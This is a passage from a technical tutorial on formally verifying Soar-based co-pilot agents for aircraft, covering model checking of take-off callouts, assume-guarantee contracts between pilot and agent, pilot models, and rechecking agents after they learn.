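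| "Abandon" | `eighty` | `abandon` |
| "V1" | `eighty` | `v_one` |
| "Rotate" | `v_one` | `rotate` |

When the agent calls "V1", `last_call` becomes `v_one`. After that it can change only to `rotate`, and then it cannot change again. The agent can call to abandon only while `last_call` is `eighty`, and no rule can return it to that value. The property therefore holds whatever the airspeed and the engines do, so this proof does not depend on the airspeed model.

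A slightly different agent shows why that independence matters. Suppose the programmer leaves `last_call` out of the conditions for "abandon" and relies on the 140-knot limit alone. The property still passes in a model where the airspeed only rises, like the 2018 one, because the speed is above 140 by the time the agent calls "V1". On a real runway, though, a gust might make the next reading fall from 140.4 to 139.8 knots. If an engine fails at that moment, the agent calls "abandon" just after calling "V1".

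The property concerns the *word* "V1", however, and the danger comes from the *speed*. If the agent has not yet said "V1", it can call for a stop above V1 without breaking the property. This requires a second safety property, in which `call_speed` stores the aircraft's true speed:

```
A[] (last_call == abandon imply call_speed < 140)
```

The four-rule agent breaks this one.

### An engine failure one knot below V1

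With the timing of the 2018 simulator set-up, a callout can come 0.4 seconds after a failure, because the next reading can be 200 milliseconds away and each of two rules takes another 100 milliseconds. In this illustrative run, an engine fails just after a reading of 139 knots, and for simplicity the aircraft keeps gaining 4.5 knots a second.

| Time after the failure | Event | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|
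| 0 seconds | The engine fails, just after a reading | 139.0 knots |
| 0.2 seconds | The next reading shows the failure | 139.9 knots |
| 0.3 seconds | The propose rule finishes | 140.35 knots |
| 0.4 seconds | The apply rule finishes and the agent calls "abandon" | 140.8 knots |
| 1.4 seconds | The pilot takes the first stopping action | 145.3 knots |

The 139.9-knot reading is within the rule's range, so every rule works as written. The callout still comes 0.8 knots above V1, and the pilot starts braking more than 5 knots above it.

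To find a safe range, let θ be the upper speed limit in the engine-failure rule, a the acceleration, r the time per rule and p the pilot's reaction time. The rule can match any reading below θ. By the time the agent has run two rules, the speed may have risen to θ + 2ar. By the pilot's first action, it may have risen to θ + a(2r + p). The limits are therefore:

- for the callout to come by V1: θ ≤ V1 − 2ar = 140 − 0.9 = 139.1 knots;
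- for the pilot to act by V1: θ ≤ V1 − a(2r + p) = 140 − 5.4 = 134.6 knots, with p = 1 second.

These formulas omit the 200-millisecond data interval because the reading already includes the speed gained while the agent waited for it. This is true only if the agent uses the reading as soon as it arrives. If a reading can be up to 200 milliseconds old when the rule tests it, the engineer should subtract another 0.9 knots, which lowers the limits to 138.2 and 133.7 knots.

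Acceleration also varies between take-offs. For a jet that gains between 3 and 6 knots a second, the second formula gives limits from 136.4 knots down to 132.8 knots. An agent with one fixed limit has to use the lowest, 132.8 knots.

A very low limit would be unsafe too. If an engine fails between the limit and V1, the agent does not call for a stop, and a crew that follows it continues the take-off on reduced thrust. The aircraft reaches 133.7 knots 1.4 seconds before V1, so with that limit it would still clear the end of the runway by the FAA's figures, though at a lower height. With a limit of 120 knots, the agent would not call for a stop after some failures more than four seconds before V1, and a heavy aircraft on a short runway might not be able to complete the take-off.

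### How to judge a result

When a property passes, the engineer should first check that the pass is not vacuous. For a property of the form `p --> q`, this means checking in Uppaal that `E<> p` holds, meaning that some run reaches a state where p is true. If `E<> airspeed == 80` fails, R1 passes vacuously because the airspeed never equals 80 in the model. A safety property such as "No call to abandon after 'V1'" also passes vacuously on the normal take-off model, where no engine fails and the agent never calls "abandon".

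Deliberately introducing a fault into the agent and rerunning the check also helps. If the engineer deletes the "V1" rule and every property still passes, none of them tests that callout. This can reveal gaps that `E<>` cannot, such as the fact that R3 allows a "Rotate" callout at 20 knots.

#### Varying the environment

The next step is to give the environment more freedom. Humphrey and Muñoz did this in a model of ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for autonomous uncrewed aircraft. They let the number of time steps to the next waypoint vary freely instead of calculating it, so the model checker Spin had to explore different arrival times. They used the model to identify a known problem in ICAROUS and propose a fix, which is weaker evidence than finding a new problem.

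In a take-off model, the speed could rise by anything from 0.6 to 1.2 knots per reading, or 3 to 6 knots a second. An engine could fail at any reading, and the airspeed indicator could freeze. The model then needs separate variables for true and indicated speed, because the rules use the indicated speed but the runway the aircraft needs depends on its true speed.

The table shows how the four-rule agent would do, worked out by hand and assuming that it can wait without halting.

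| Environment | Ends with "Rotate" or "abandon" | No "abandon" after the word "V1" | No "abandon" at a true speed of 140 knots or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rises, no failures | Holds | Holds emptily | Holds emptily |
| Speed rises, an engine may fail at any reading | Holds | Holds | Fails, but holds if the rule's limit is 134 knots |
| As above, and the speed reading may freeze | Fails | Holds | Fails with either limit |

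The frozen reading is the most dangerous case. If the indicator stops at 100 knots while the aircraft accelerates to 150, the agent never calls "V1", and its last callout remains "80 knots". If an engine then fails, the agent calls for a stop even though the aircraft is already 10 knots above V1. Lowering the limit to 134 does not help, because the indicated speed is still 100. The agent needs a second source of airspeed and a rule for what to do when the two readings differ.

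Fixed values also need scrutiny. Humphrey and Muñoz set the length of the flight plan to six and argued that the software's logic does not change with the length. That argument is weaker for V1. A light aircraft may have a low V1 and a high acceleration, which leaves less time between the 80-knot callout and V1 and requires a larger margin. The engineer can have the model set V1 and the acceleration nondeterministically at the start of each run, so that the checker examines all the combinations.

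#### Failing the engine at every speed

Injecting engine faults at arbitrary times, much as the 2018 designers did in the simulator, is a poor way to find the late call to abandon take-off. With a limit of 140 knots and readings 0.9 knots apart, usually only one reading in each take-off leads to a callout above V1. If the engine is equally likely to fail at any speed between 80 and 140 knots, the chance that it fails at that reading is 0.9 in 60, or 1.5 percent. A tester would need about 200 simulated take-offs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the late call at least once.

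Making the engine fail once at each reading takes only 67 runs to cover the same range of speeds, and is certain to find the fault if the readings occur at the same speeds in every run. A model checker needs only a single check, in which the engine may fail at any step.

The engineer should also check engine failures at speeds outside the procedure's range. If an engine fails at 40 knots, the four-rule agent makes no call for almost nine seconds. It then calls "80 knots" and, immediately after, "abandon". This satisfies every property discussed so far, since the agent does eventually call for the stop, well below V1. But a crew would normally stop at once for a failure at 40 knots, when stopping is easy. The fault is in the requirements, which cover engine failures only from 80 knots upwards.

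#### Replaying counterexamples

When a property fails, the engineer has to find the source of the counterexample. Humphrey and Muñoz list the specification, the model and the design as possible sources. Replaying the counterexample on the Soar agent helps to tell them apart.

To replay the late callout, the engineer would give the agent a reading of 139.0 knots with a healthy engine, followed by 139.9 knots with a failed one. Writing these values directly into the agent's working memory is better than flying the take-off again in X-Plane, where the readings would probably fall at slightly different speeds. The replay also has to keep the original timing, because the fault depends on how much speed the aircraft gains while the rules run.

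If the real agent also calls "abandon" above V1, the design is at fault. If it behaves differently from the model, the model is at fault. The 2018 model could produce such false alarms because its airspeed could change between a proposal and its callout. If the agent behaves as the model does but a pilot would find nothing wrong with it, the property is at fault. For example, the version of R1 with `>= 80` fails because the agent does not repeat "Airspeed alive" at 150 knots.

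An endless counterexample cannot be replayed in full, but the engineer can run the agent through the loop twice and compare its working memory after each round. If the memory contents and the inputs are the same both times, and the rules are deterministic, the agent will stay in the loop for as long as the inputs repeat.

### How likely is a late stop?

All these checks show whether something *can* happen. But pilots' reaction times vary, and if the model allows a slow enough pilot, a late stop is always possible. The 2018 designers said they could later add human reaction times and sensor errors as uncertainties.

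Some of the same researchers have since worked on a tool that calculates probabilities. Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues presented *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models: A Translation Framework from Soar to PRISM* on 5 May 2026, according to NFM 2026's *Schedule* (2026), the programme of a NASA symposium on formal methods. PRISM is a model checker for systems with probabilistic behaviour, such as Markov chains, in which each possible next step has a probability.

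The paper is listed among the publications of MATRICS (*Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security*), a project led by Collins Aerospace and funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The project studies people who use mixed-reality equipment, which combines real and virtual images, and attacks that might distract or confuse them, so the paper is probably not about take-off.

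A similar translation would still be useful for the take-off agent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 percent of pilots react to "abandon" in 1 second, 20 percent in 1.5 seconds and 10 percent in 2 seconds. The engine-failure rule has a limit of 134.6 knots, and the reading that first shows the failure is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 knots to that limit. In PRISM, the engineer would write the question as:

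```
P=? [ F late ]
```

This asks for the probability that the model eventually reaches a state labelled `late`, meaning that the pilot's first stopping action comes above V1. Pilots who react in 1 second are never late. Those who need 1.5 seconds are late if the reading is above 132.35 knots, and those who need 2 seconds are late if it is above 130.1. The probability is

(0.2 × 2.25 + 0.1 × 4.5) / 54.6 ≈ 0.016,

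or about one late stop in every 60 calls to abandon. Uppaal's ordinary check would report only that a late stop is possible.

Lowering the limit to 130.1 knots would remove these late stops. But the agent would then not call for a stop after some failures that happen as early as 2.2 seconds before V1, when continuing is also riskier than usual.

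## Checking the pilot and the co-pilot agent together

A human-machine team can be unsafe even if the agent is correct. Suppose the air-taxi agent detects that the satellite position is wrong and warns the pilot, as required. If the pilot is busy and does not respond, the aircraft keeps navigating by the wrong position, even though all the agent's rules worked. To find such cases, an engineer has to model the pilot as well as the agent.

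A model of the full agent program, the pilot and the aircraft would usually be too large to search, so engineers describe each part by a contract. A contract consists of guarantees about what a part does, given assumptions about what it receives. The check then has two levels:

- at the team level, the guarantees of the pilot and the agent together must imply the property that the team needs;
- at the component level, the agent's program must keep the agent's guarantees.

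The first check works without the agent's rules and the second without the pilot, but nobody can run a component-level check on the pilot.

### The air-taxi model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied this method in 2021 to the air-taxi agent, which they flew in the X-Plane simulator with the AW609, a tilt-rotor aircraft. In the unreliable-sensor scenario, the GPS position differs from the laser and inertial positions. In the aborted-landing scenario, the pilot abandons the landing, the agent presents the best alternative site and the reasons for choosing it, and the pilot accepts that site or asks for others.

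The researchers modelled the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing the components of embedded systems and their connections. The model contains the pilot, the agent, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. The weight sensor is included because the pilot can no longer abandon a landing once the aircraft is on the ground.

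The contracts are written in AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, which adds contracts to AADL and passes them to a model checker. AGREE can also test whether a component's requirements conflict with one another. For a pilot, this test can show that the requirements are logically compatible, but not that a person could meet them.

The agent judges a sensor reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, with limits that depend on the height above the ground. If the GPS position is close enough to the laser position, for example, both sensors count as reliable. The number of reliable sensors is therefore zero, two or three, but never one, and the researchers proved this as three of their nine team properties.

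Because this rule measures only agreement, the agent would reject a correct GPS position if the laser and inertial positions had the same error.

### When an unreliable sensor may stay in use

One of the nine properties limits when the aircraft may go on using a sensor that the agent considers unreliable. For the GPS, it requires at least one of these conditions to be true at step t:

- (a) the pilot disagrees that the GPS is unreliable;
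- (b) the GPS was still reliable at step t − 1;
- (c) no sensor was reliable at step t − 1.

Three guarantees, slightly simplified here, are enough to prove it:

- **Pilot.** The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about the GPS at step t exactly when the agent reported it as unreliable at step t − 1.
- **Agent, recommendation.** Whenever some sensor is reliable, the agent recommends a reliable one.
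- **Agent, switching.** At step t, the agent changes to the sensor it recommended at t − 1 if the pilot agrees that the one in use is unreliable. Otherwise it keeps the one in use.

Suppose the GPS is in use and unreliable at step t, and that (b) and (c) are both false. Then at t − 1 the GPS was already unreliable and another sensor was reliable, so the agent recommended a sensor other than the GPS. The agent changes only to the recommended sensor, so the aircraft cannot have changed to the GPS at step t and must already have been using it at t − 1.

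Under the pilot's guarantee, the pilot must now answer. If the pilot had agreed, the agent would have switched to the other sensor, and the GPS would no longer be in use. So the pilot disagreed, which is condition (a).

The property leaves the final say with the pilot, so a pilot who keeps disagreeing can keep a bad sensor in use indefinitely. It also depends on the pilot answering exactly one step after the report, and again at every step while the report continues. No human could keep this contract if a step lasted 200 milliseconds, as it does in the take-off simulator. The model does not fix the length of a step, so someone has to choose one long enough for a person to answer.

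### Checking the agent against its contract

For the component level, the researchers translated the agent into nuXmv and ran 50 queries.

| Scenario | Queries | Steps of execution per query |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sensor | 24 | 6 to 67 |
| Aborted landing | 26 | 44 to 140 |

Some queries checked whether the agent reaches a certain state, such as an altitude above 10,000. Others checked whether a limit always holds, such as a throttle setting of at most 1.0, and others tested responses to events, such as marking the GPS as unreliable when its error exceeds the limit.

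The researchers also ran the checks without their input template, which describes how the AW609 and its sensors behave. In one counterexample, the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, which only shows that the model needed physical constraints. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the agent had finished its diagnosis. That could happen on a real flight, for instance if the aircraft passes in and out of the shadow of tall buildings, so an engineer should be wary of a template that rules it out.

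Proof and simulation together brought nine errors to light:

| Where the error arose | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's design | 5 | No rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; no rule for the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; the abort command stayed set after the agent had dealt with it; a missing "equals" let the throttle exceed 1.0; no check that the replacement sensor was reliable |
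| Translation to nuXmv | 2 | An unnecessary variable and wrong number types |
| Agent's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses in the choice of the recommended sensor |
| Pilot's "requirements" | 1 | The choice of landing site came one step too late |

Of the seven errors other than the two translation errors, four concern a message from the pilot: one involves the answer about the sensor, one the abort command, and two the choice of a landing site. A check of only the agent's calculations could easily have missed these four.

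Delays caused another problem in the connection between the agent and the Java program that carries out its commands. The program needed time to act, so the agent detected no effect and repeated the command. The researchers solved this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

#### The replacement sensor that nobody checked

The missing check on the replacement sensor is the most instructive of the nine errors because it shows a gap between the AGREE model and the Soar agent. In the AGREE model, the agent recommends a reliable sensor and then changes to it. The Soar agent did not represent a recommended sensor, and when the pilot agreed, it changed sensors without checking the new one.

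The researchers had developed the agent and the architecture model in parallel, and the two no longer matched. The flawed agent still satisfied the nuXmv property, which required only that the agent not change sensors until one was faulty and the pilot agreed. The researchers noticed the mismatch when they compared the AGREE requirements with the nuXmv properties one by one.

With three sensors, the team property still holds despite the flaw, but by luck. If the GPS is unreliable, the other two sensors are either both reliable or both unreliable, since exactly one reliable sensor is impossible. If both are reliable, changing to either is fine. If both are unreliable, there is no reliable sensor to change to, and condition (c) allows the result.

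If a later version added a fourth sensor, a radio beacon, the GPS and the laser could both be wrong while the inertial position and the beacon agreed. The flawed agent might then switch from the GPS to the laser, even though two good sensors were available. The AGREE proof would still pass, because it applies to an agent that checks whether a sensor is good before switching to it.

The researchers recommend building the agent from the interface and requirements in the architecture model and keeping the agent and the model consistent. Until a tool does this automatically, an engineer needs a list that pairs every guarantee with a property of the program, and must check each pair for missing conditions.

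### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 study assumed that the pilot always answers alerts and left the case of no answer to later work. In 2025, Ganeriwala and colleagues removed this assumption using AMASE (Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering), which extends AGREE to model faults. The engineer describes how a component can fail, and the checker looks for a run in which the failure violates a team property. In this study, the component is the pilot, and the failure is not answering an alert.

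Two requirements failed. One was the requirement that the pilot respond, which a silent pilot breaks by definition. The other was the property about unreliable sensors, for which AMASE produced this counterexample of two steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's judgement of it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Size of its error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Was it reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
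| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Property | Holds | Fails |

At step 0, the sensor has only just become unreliable, so condition (b) holds. The pilot is not yet required to answer. The model has no earlier step, so the values for "one step earlier" are set by convention.

The pilot's answer is due at step 1 but does not come. Condition (a) fails because silence is not disagreement. Condition (b) fails because the sensor was already unreliable at step 0, and (c) fails because sensor 2 was available. The agent satisfied its contract throughout, since it must keep the sensor in use without the pilot's agreement to do otherwise.

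Sensor 1 stays in use for the aircraft's position whether the pilot disagrees or stays silent. But a pilot who disagrees has made a decision, perhaps after looking out of the window, while a silent pilot may not have noticed the alert. Under the property, disagreement is acceptable and silence is a failure.

Davis, who led the project, also lists a *delayed* answer among the faults the team analysed with AMASE. Late answers are probably more common than no answer, and they raise the question of how long the agent should wait.

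### Changing sensors after five seconds

The 2025 agent can change sensors on its own if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. This breaks the old guarantee that the agent switches only with the pilot's agreement, so an engineer has to rewrite that guarantee. The team property also needs a fourth exception, (d), for when fewer than five seconds have passed since the alert. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers about 260 metres in five seconds, which matters much more between buildings than in open country.

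Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the new version in X-Plane, including runs without pilot input, and the agent switched sensors when necessary. They do not report rerunning the AMASE check, so it remains unproved that switching sensors eliminates the counterexample.

The agent may not change sensors when the pilot does not answer, because it does so alone only if the error is "within a safety threshold". This could mean that the error is small enough, in which case the agent leaves the largest errors to a pilot who is not answering. It could also mean that the error has reached the safety range, the most serious of the paper's four ranges, in which case the agent acts alone only on large errors. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, since the same phrase describes the errors for which the agent always warns. But the errors in the counterexample are only at levels 1 and 2,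 below the safety range, so on that reading the agent would still do nothing and the property would still fail.

#### What remains of the pilot's final say

The researchers maintain that the pilot keeps ultimate authority over final decisions, which is true when the pilot answers in time. But the switch reverses the effect of not answering in time, which used to keep the current sensor and now approves the change.

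Pilots are most likely to be silent when they are incapacitated or busy. The switch clearly helps an incapacitated pilot. But a busy pilot may have good reason to trust the GPS and be in the middle of a radio call. The switch then takes away a decision for which the pilot is still responsible, and the pilot has to watch for a change they did not order. If the two sensors that outvoted the GPS share an error, the switch also leaves the aircraft with a worse position estimate than before.

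An engineer could preserve more of the pilot's authority by adding two guarantees. First, the agent would announce every change it makes on its own. Second, the pilot could reverse any such change at any time, and the agent would not repeat it without new evidence. The agent's decision would then stand only while the pilot stayed silent. Both guarantees are easy to write in AGREE and check in nuXmv.

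### What an engineer may assume of a pilot

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose a specification on a person. They treat these requirements as expected behaviour, to be tested with pilots in a simulator. They also point out that the interface can enforce some of them, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing.

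An interface can prevent a pilot from giving a command at the wrong time, which is enough to ensure many safety properties, but it cannot make the pilot respond. Progress properties that depend on the pilot therefore always rest on evidence about human behaviour.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when that evidence is too narrow. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted activation, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorised procedure. These assumptions amount to a contract on the pilot's behaviour, and they were consistent with official guidance.

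Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, and not the sensor failure that could cause that movement. On the real flights, the sensor failure also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination. Each reacted differently, and none reacted as the assessment had assumed. Two of the flights crashed, killing 346 people.

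A contract on the pilot's behavior should therefore state its test conditions, including all the failure's other effects in the cockpit. For example, a GPS fault might trigger several warnings besides the agent's. After the accidents, the NTSB called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond.

The contract also has to cover more than response time, which is all that a five-second limit addresses. Neogi and colleagues argue that a pilot needs enough time, situational awareness and skill to intervene, and that skill can fade when automation does most of the flying.

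### Kinds of pilot model

A contract describes what the pilot does, but not why or how often the pilot fails to do it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models that go further. Three kinds are particularly relevant to a co-pilot agent.

| Kind | What it can reveal | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model: a hierarchy of activities broken down into single actions | Whether a skipped or repeated action can lead to danger | Procedures, observation and expert knowledge of the task | The engineer usually has to put the errors in by hand |
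| Cognitive model: perception, memory and decisions | Why a pilot might miss an alert or choose the wrong action | Psychological theory and a large effort to capture the pilot's knowledge | Complex, brittle and hard to search exhaustively |
| Probabilistic model: chances of moving from one state to another | How likely a late or missing response is | Measured frequencies of errors and response times | Transfers poorly to other tasks and settings |

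The silent pilot in AMASE resembles a task model with one error added by hand. This model shows that silence is dangerous, but not when to expect it. A cognitive model might predict silence during a radio call, and a probabilistic model could estimate how often the pilot takes more than five seconds to answer.

Few formal models combine these strengths. Of the twelve entries in Wang and Pinto's comparison of formal models, five handle timing, only one handles probabilities, and none comes with an integrated tool. Three represent what people know or believe. Researchers used one of these three to analyse the loss of Air France flight 447 and concluded that just before the crash the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays.

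Wang and Pinto recommend contracts to keep the analysis manageable, because an engineer can check parts separately and then combine the results. They also point out that contracts are difficult to apply to people. Measuring the workload of two tasks separately doesn't show how demanding they are together, so researchers usually have to measure the pair again. A pilot might meet one contract by answering a sensor alert in three seconds and another by choosing a landing site in ten, yet meet neither when both tasks come at once.

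#### Learning a small model from a large one

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to get the benefits of a cognitive model without its size. They started with an ACT-R model of a car driver. A learning algorithm fed it sequences of inputs, recorded its responses and built a small finite-state machine that behaves the same way. Each input was one of four levels of the time gap to the car ahead. The machine has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in each state.

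The researchers then treated driving as a game between the automation and the driver. Uppaal searched for a strategy that prevents a collision whatever the modelled driver and the car ahead do, and whatever sensor errors occur in the model. In the strategy it found, the automation does not intervene when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high.

A similar rule, with the limit based on the danger, would suit the air-taxi agent better than a fixed five seconds. The agent could then wait longer in open country and act sooner close to a building.

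The method is still at an early stage. The learned machine always responds to a given history in the same way, but real drivers do not. The researchers added the timing by hand and have not yet applied the step that would feed failed strategies back into the learning. They acknowledge that such methods assume the automation can observe the driver's mental state, which a real car can only estimate. In the published sample run, the car's acceleration differs from the one the driver chose in two of the three rows where the automation should leave the driver alone. The columns may simply be offset from one another, but the paper does not explain the difference.

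Another approach comes from robotics. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of requirements for robots that help people dress, cites a project that modelled humans and service robots as automata with both discrete states and continuous change. The project used statistical model checking, which runs a model many times at random to estimate the probability of success. This method can handle larger models than an exhaustive search, but it can miss a rare failure.

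Tests of language models as co-pilots mostly leave the human out. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives a language model the role of pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, where it reads the aircraft's state and operates systems during emergency procedures. Instructions stand in for the pilot flying. The benchmark tests the model's actions on the chosen tasks, but not how the pair would cope if the pilot misheard or did not reply.

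### A contract for the "abandon" call

The same method works for the take-off example. The numbers are the illustrative ones used earlier, with V1 at 140 knots. The team property is that *if the pilot stops because of the agent's call, the first stopping action comes at or below V1*. It needs three contracts:

- **Aircraft.** The speed rises by at most 4.5 knots a second.
- **Agent.** The agent calls "abandon" only on a reading below a limit θ, and within 0.2 seconds of that reading.
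- **Pilot.** Within one second of the call, the pilot either takes the first stopping action or decides to continue. A pilot who has decided to continue does not stop later because of the same call.

The speed at the first stopping action is then at most θ + 5.4 knots, so the property holds for θ up to 134.6 knots, the limit found earlier. The pilot's contract also allows the pilot to continue, so the decision remains with the pilot.

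In the next example, the pilot may take longer than a second to respond. The first reading to show an engine failure is 134 knots, and the call comes at 134.9 knots.

| Pilot's response | Speed at the first stopping action | Team property |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after 1 second | 139.4 knots | Holds |
| Decides to continue | None | Holds |
| Hesitates, then stops after 2 seconds | 143.9 knots | Fails |

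The five-second solution would not work here, because the aircraft gains 22.5 knots in five seconds and the agent has no authority to brake. It can withdraw its advice, however. If the pilot has not begun to stop when the aircraft reaches V1, the agent could call "continue", a distinct phrase that crews would have to learn in training. The agent would also need to sense the brakes and thrust levers, so that it never makes this call when the pilot is already stopping.

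Like any other callout, the withdrawal can take 0.4 seconds, in which the aircraft gains 1.8 knots. For the withdrawal to finish by V1, the agent must start looking for a missing response at 138.2 knots. With θ at 134.6 knots, a pilot who uses the full second may not act until 140 knots, and could hear "continue" while reaching for the brakes. The pilot's one second to respond must therefore end by 138.2 knots, which lowers θ to 132.8 knots. The agent then makes no stop call for failures that first appear in the last 1.6 seconds before V1, up from 1.2 seconds.

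The one-second figure needs evidence from pilots. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99 in 100 responses come within a second, an operator would need about 300 independent trials with no late responses. The engine failures would have to come as a surprise, since a pilot who has volunteered for an engine-failure study is waiting for the call. The simulator would also have to reproduce what else happens when an engine fails at 130 knots, including the swing to one side, the noise and the other warnings.

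## Checking a co-pilot agent that learns

A proof about a Soar agent covers the rules and preferences that the engineer translated, so anything the agent learns afterwards may fall outside it. The published agents learn by chunking, which adds a rule when the agent resolves an impasse, and by reinforcement learning, which keeps the existing rules and adjusts the numbers that rank their candidates.

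A newly learned rule, or chunk, can produce runs that the checked model does not include, so it can invalidate any earlier result. For example, the proof that the take-off agent never calls "abandon" after "V1" relied on a list of the only four ways `last_call` can change. A learned rule that writes to `last_call` would add a fifth way, which the proof does not cover.

Changing the numbers adds no actions and affects only which candidate Soar selects. If the checker explored every choice between the candidates, the earlier proof still holds. But if the translator fixed the order of the candidates, as the 2021 translator did by listing operators by priority, the agent may learn to take a branch that the checker never explored.

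### What a chunk contains

Take the original four-rule agent, which reaches a tie between "abandon" and "V1" when an engine fails at 140 knots. Suppose the engineer gives it rules for substates that estimate the result of each callout, and these rules wrongly favour stopping. Soar passes the result up from the substate and stores a chunk like this illustrative one:

```
sp {learned*prefer-abandon
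   (state <top> ^operator <a> +
                ^operator <v> +)
   (<a> ^name call-abandon)
   (<v> ^name call-v1)
-->
   (<top> ^operator <a> > <v>)}
```

The last line gives "abandon" preference over "V1". The next time both are candidates, there is no impasse and the agent calls "abandon" at once, which is dangerous. Before it learned this chunk, the agent would have stayed silent for one reading and then called "V1" late.

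The chunk's conditions come from the parts of working memory that the reasoning used. If the substate rules did not test the length of the runway, the chunk does not test it either, so it applies on runways of any length.

### A lost radio link and two timers

In NASA's 2021 lost-link study, Neogi and colleagues tested chunking on an uncrewed cargo aircraft that loses contact with its ground station. They wanted the agent's learning to follow the ways people keep flights safe. They drew their 19 resilient strategies from 39 narratives by pilots and controllers in the Charlotte incident reports, and grouped them under four abilities from the Resilience Analysis Grid, a framework by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel.

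| Ability | Strategies | Example in the lost-link agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | 5 | Prepares a different plan for each level of population below |
| Monitor | 3 | Compares sensor data with a population database and the projected course |
| Respond | 7 | Shortens an 8-minute timer if a populated area is less than two minutes ahead |
| Learn | 4 | Compares timers of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes over several flights |

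The procedures came from other sources, including a flight manual for the MQ-9 military drone and interviews with drone pilots. When the link fails, the agent starts a timer and acts according to the area below the aircraft.

| Contingency | Area below | Timer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Populated to lightly populated | 1 minute | Return to base if the link has not come back |
| C3 | Lightly populated | 8 minutes | Return to base if the link has not come back |
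| C4 | Unpopulated | 1 minute | Descend to try to regain the link, and stay on course |

C2 and C3 both apply over a lightly populated area, and the agent has no basis for choosing between the two timers. A long timer gives the link more time to return, so the mission is more likely to continue. But the aircraft must not fly over a populated area for more than a minute without a link.

Neogi and colleagues report that the agent learned to create timers of 2 and 4 minutes and to prefer shorter ones. The chunk, or learned rule, that they publish compares a candidate with a 4-minute timer to one with a 2-minute timer and prefers the 2-minute one. They print this rule twice, once as the learned 4-minute timer and once as the learned preference, so they never show a rule that creates a timer.

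In their interpretation, the agent had learned to check the area below more often because its forecasts of where it would meet a populated area were uncertain. But the published chunk tests only the two timer lengths, so any benefit from more frequent checks depends on other rules that test the population when a timer ends.

Even if the agent prefers the shorter timer, the aircraft can still exceed the one-minute limit. If it reaches a town 30 seconds after losing the link, a 2-minute timer leaves it over the town for 90 seconds. Preventing this requires a separate rule, and the researchers used Uppaal to check one that says the agent must command the aircraft to turn round when a 1-minute timer has expired over a populated area.

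That was one of five requirements about the contingencies. Two others overlap in the same way as the timers: when the link is lost over a lightly populated area, one requires the agent to start C2 and the other requires it to start C3. Both requirements can hold if the agent starts one contingency after the other, or if the queries test only whether each *can* start.

The researchers added a sixth requirement for the learned rules, split it into two parts, and checked each part 100 times on a laptop.

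| Requirement | Mean time | Standard deviation | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a: a tie between operators occurs | 1.21 seconds | 0.054 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
| 6b: the agent resolves ties by selecting the best learned solution | 20.85 seconds | 1.19 seconds | 23.97 seconds |

Requirement 6a is useful because 6b would pass trivially in a model without ties. It also means the model included more of Soar's preference test than the 2018 translator did. But 6b covers only how the agent chooses, so a "best learned solution" can still be unsafe if the agent learned from poor forecasts.

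The study also does not show how much the strategies helped, because the researchers used them partly to classify rules the agent already had and did not compare the agent with one that learned without them.

### Does the approach scale?

The 100 runs repeated the same checks on the same model, so these times show that the checking time is steady, but not how it grows with larger models. They therefore do not support Neogi and colleagues' conclusion that their approach scales. Testing that would require a series of models with progressively more timers, contingencies or learned rules.

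The number of preference sets to check could become a problem as timers are added. Four timers form six pairs, and for each pair the agent may learn to prefer one timer, the other or neither. By a rough count, that gives 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of preferences. Checking each set separately, at 20.85 seconds per set, would take a little over four hours. Eight timers form 28 pairs, which gives about 23 trillion sets.

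An engineer would not have to check them one by one, because a model checker can search many possibilities at once. But the count shows that one small agent is weak evidence about larger ones. The times are still encouraging for the more modest purpose of rechecking a small agent on the ground after it has learned something.

The agent also logs its decisions to turn back so that other aircraft can use them. If these shared data change another agent's rules or preferences, that agent needs a new check, even if it has not flown since its last one.

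### Learning when a pilot wants a warning

The air-taxi agent uses reinforcement learning to find out how large a position error must be before the pilot wants a warning. Soar stores what the agent learns as numbers attached to operators. Soar is more likely to select an operator with a higher number, but it uses the numbers only in the last step of the preference test, when the remaining candidates are otherwise equal.

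After each reward, Soar updates the number Q for the chosen operator. In the usual form of the calculation,

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q).

Here r is the reward, Q′ is the value of the next choice, α is the learning rate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In Soar, α is 0.3 and γ is 0.9 by default. If the episode ends after the warning, there is no next choice, so Q′ is zero.

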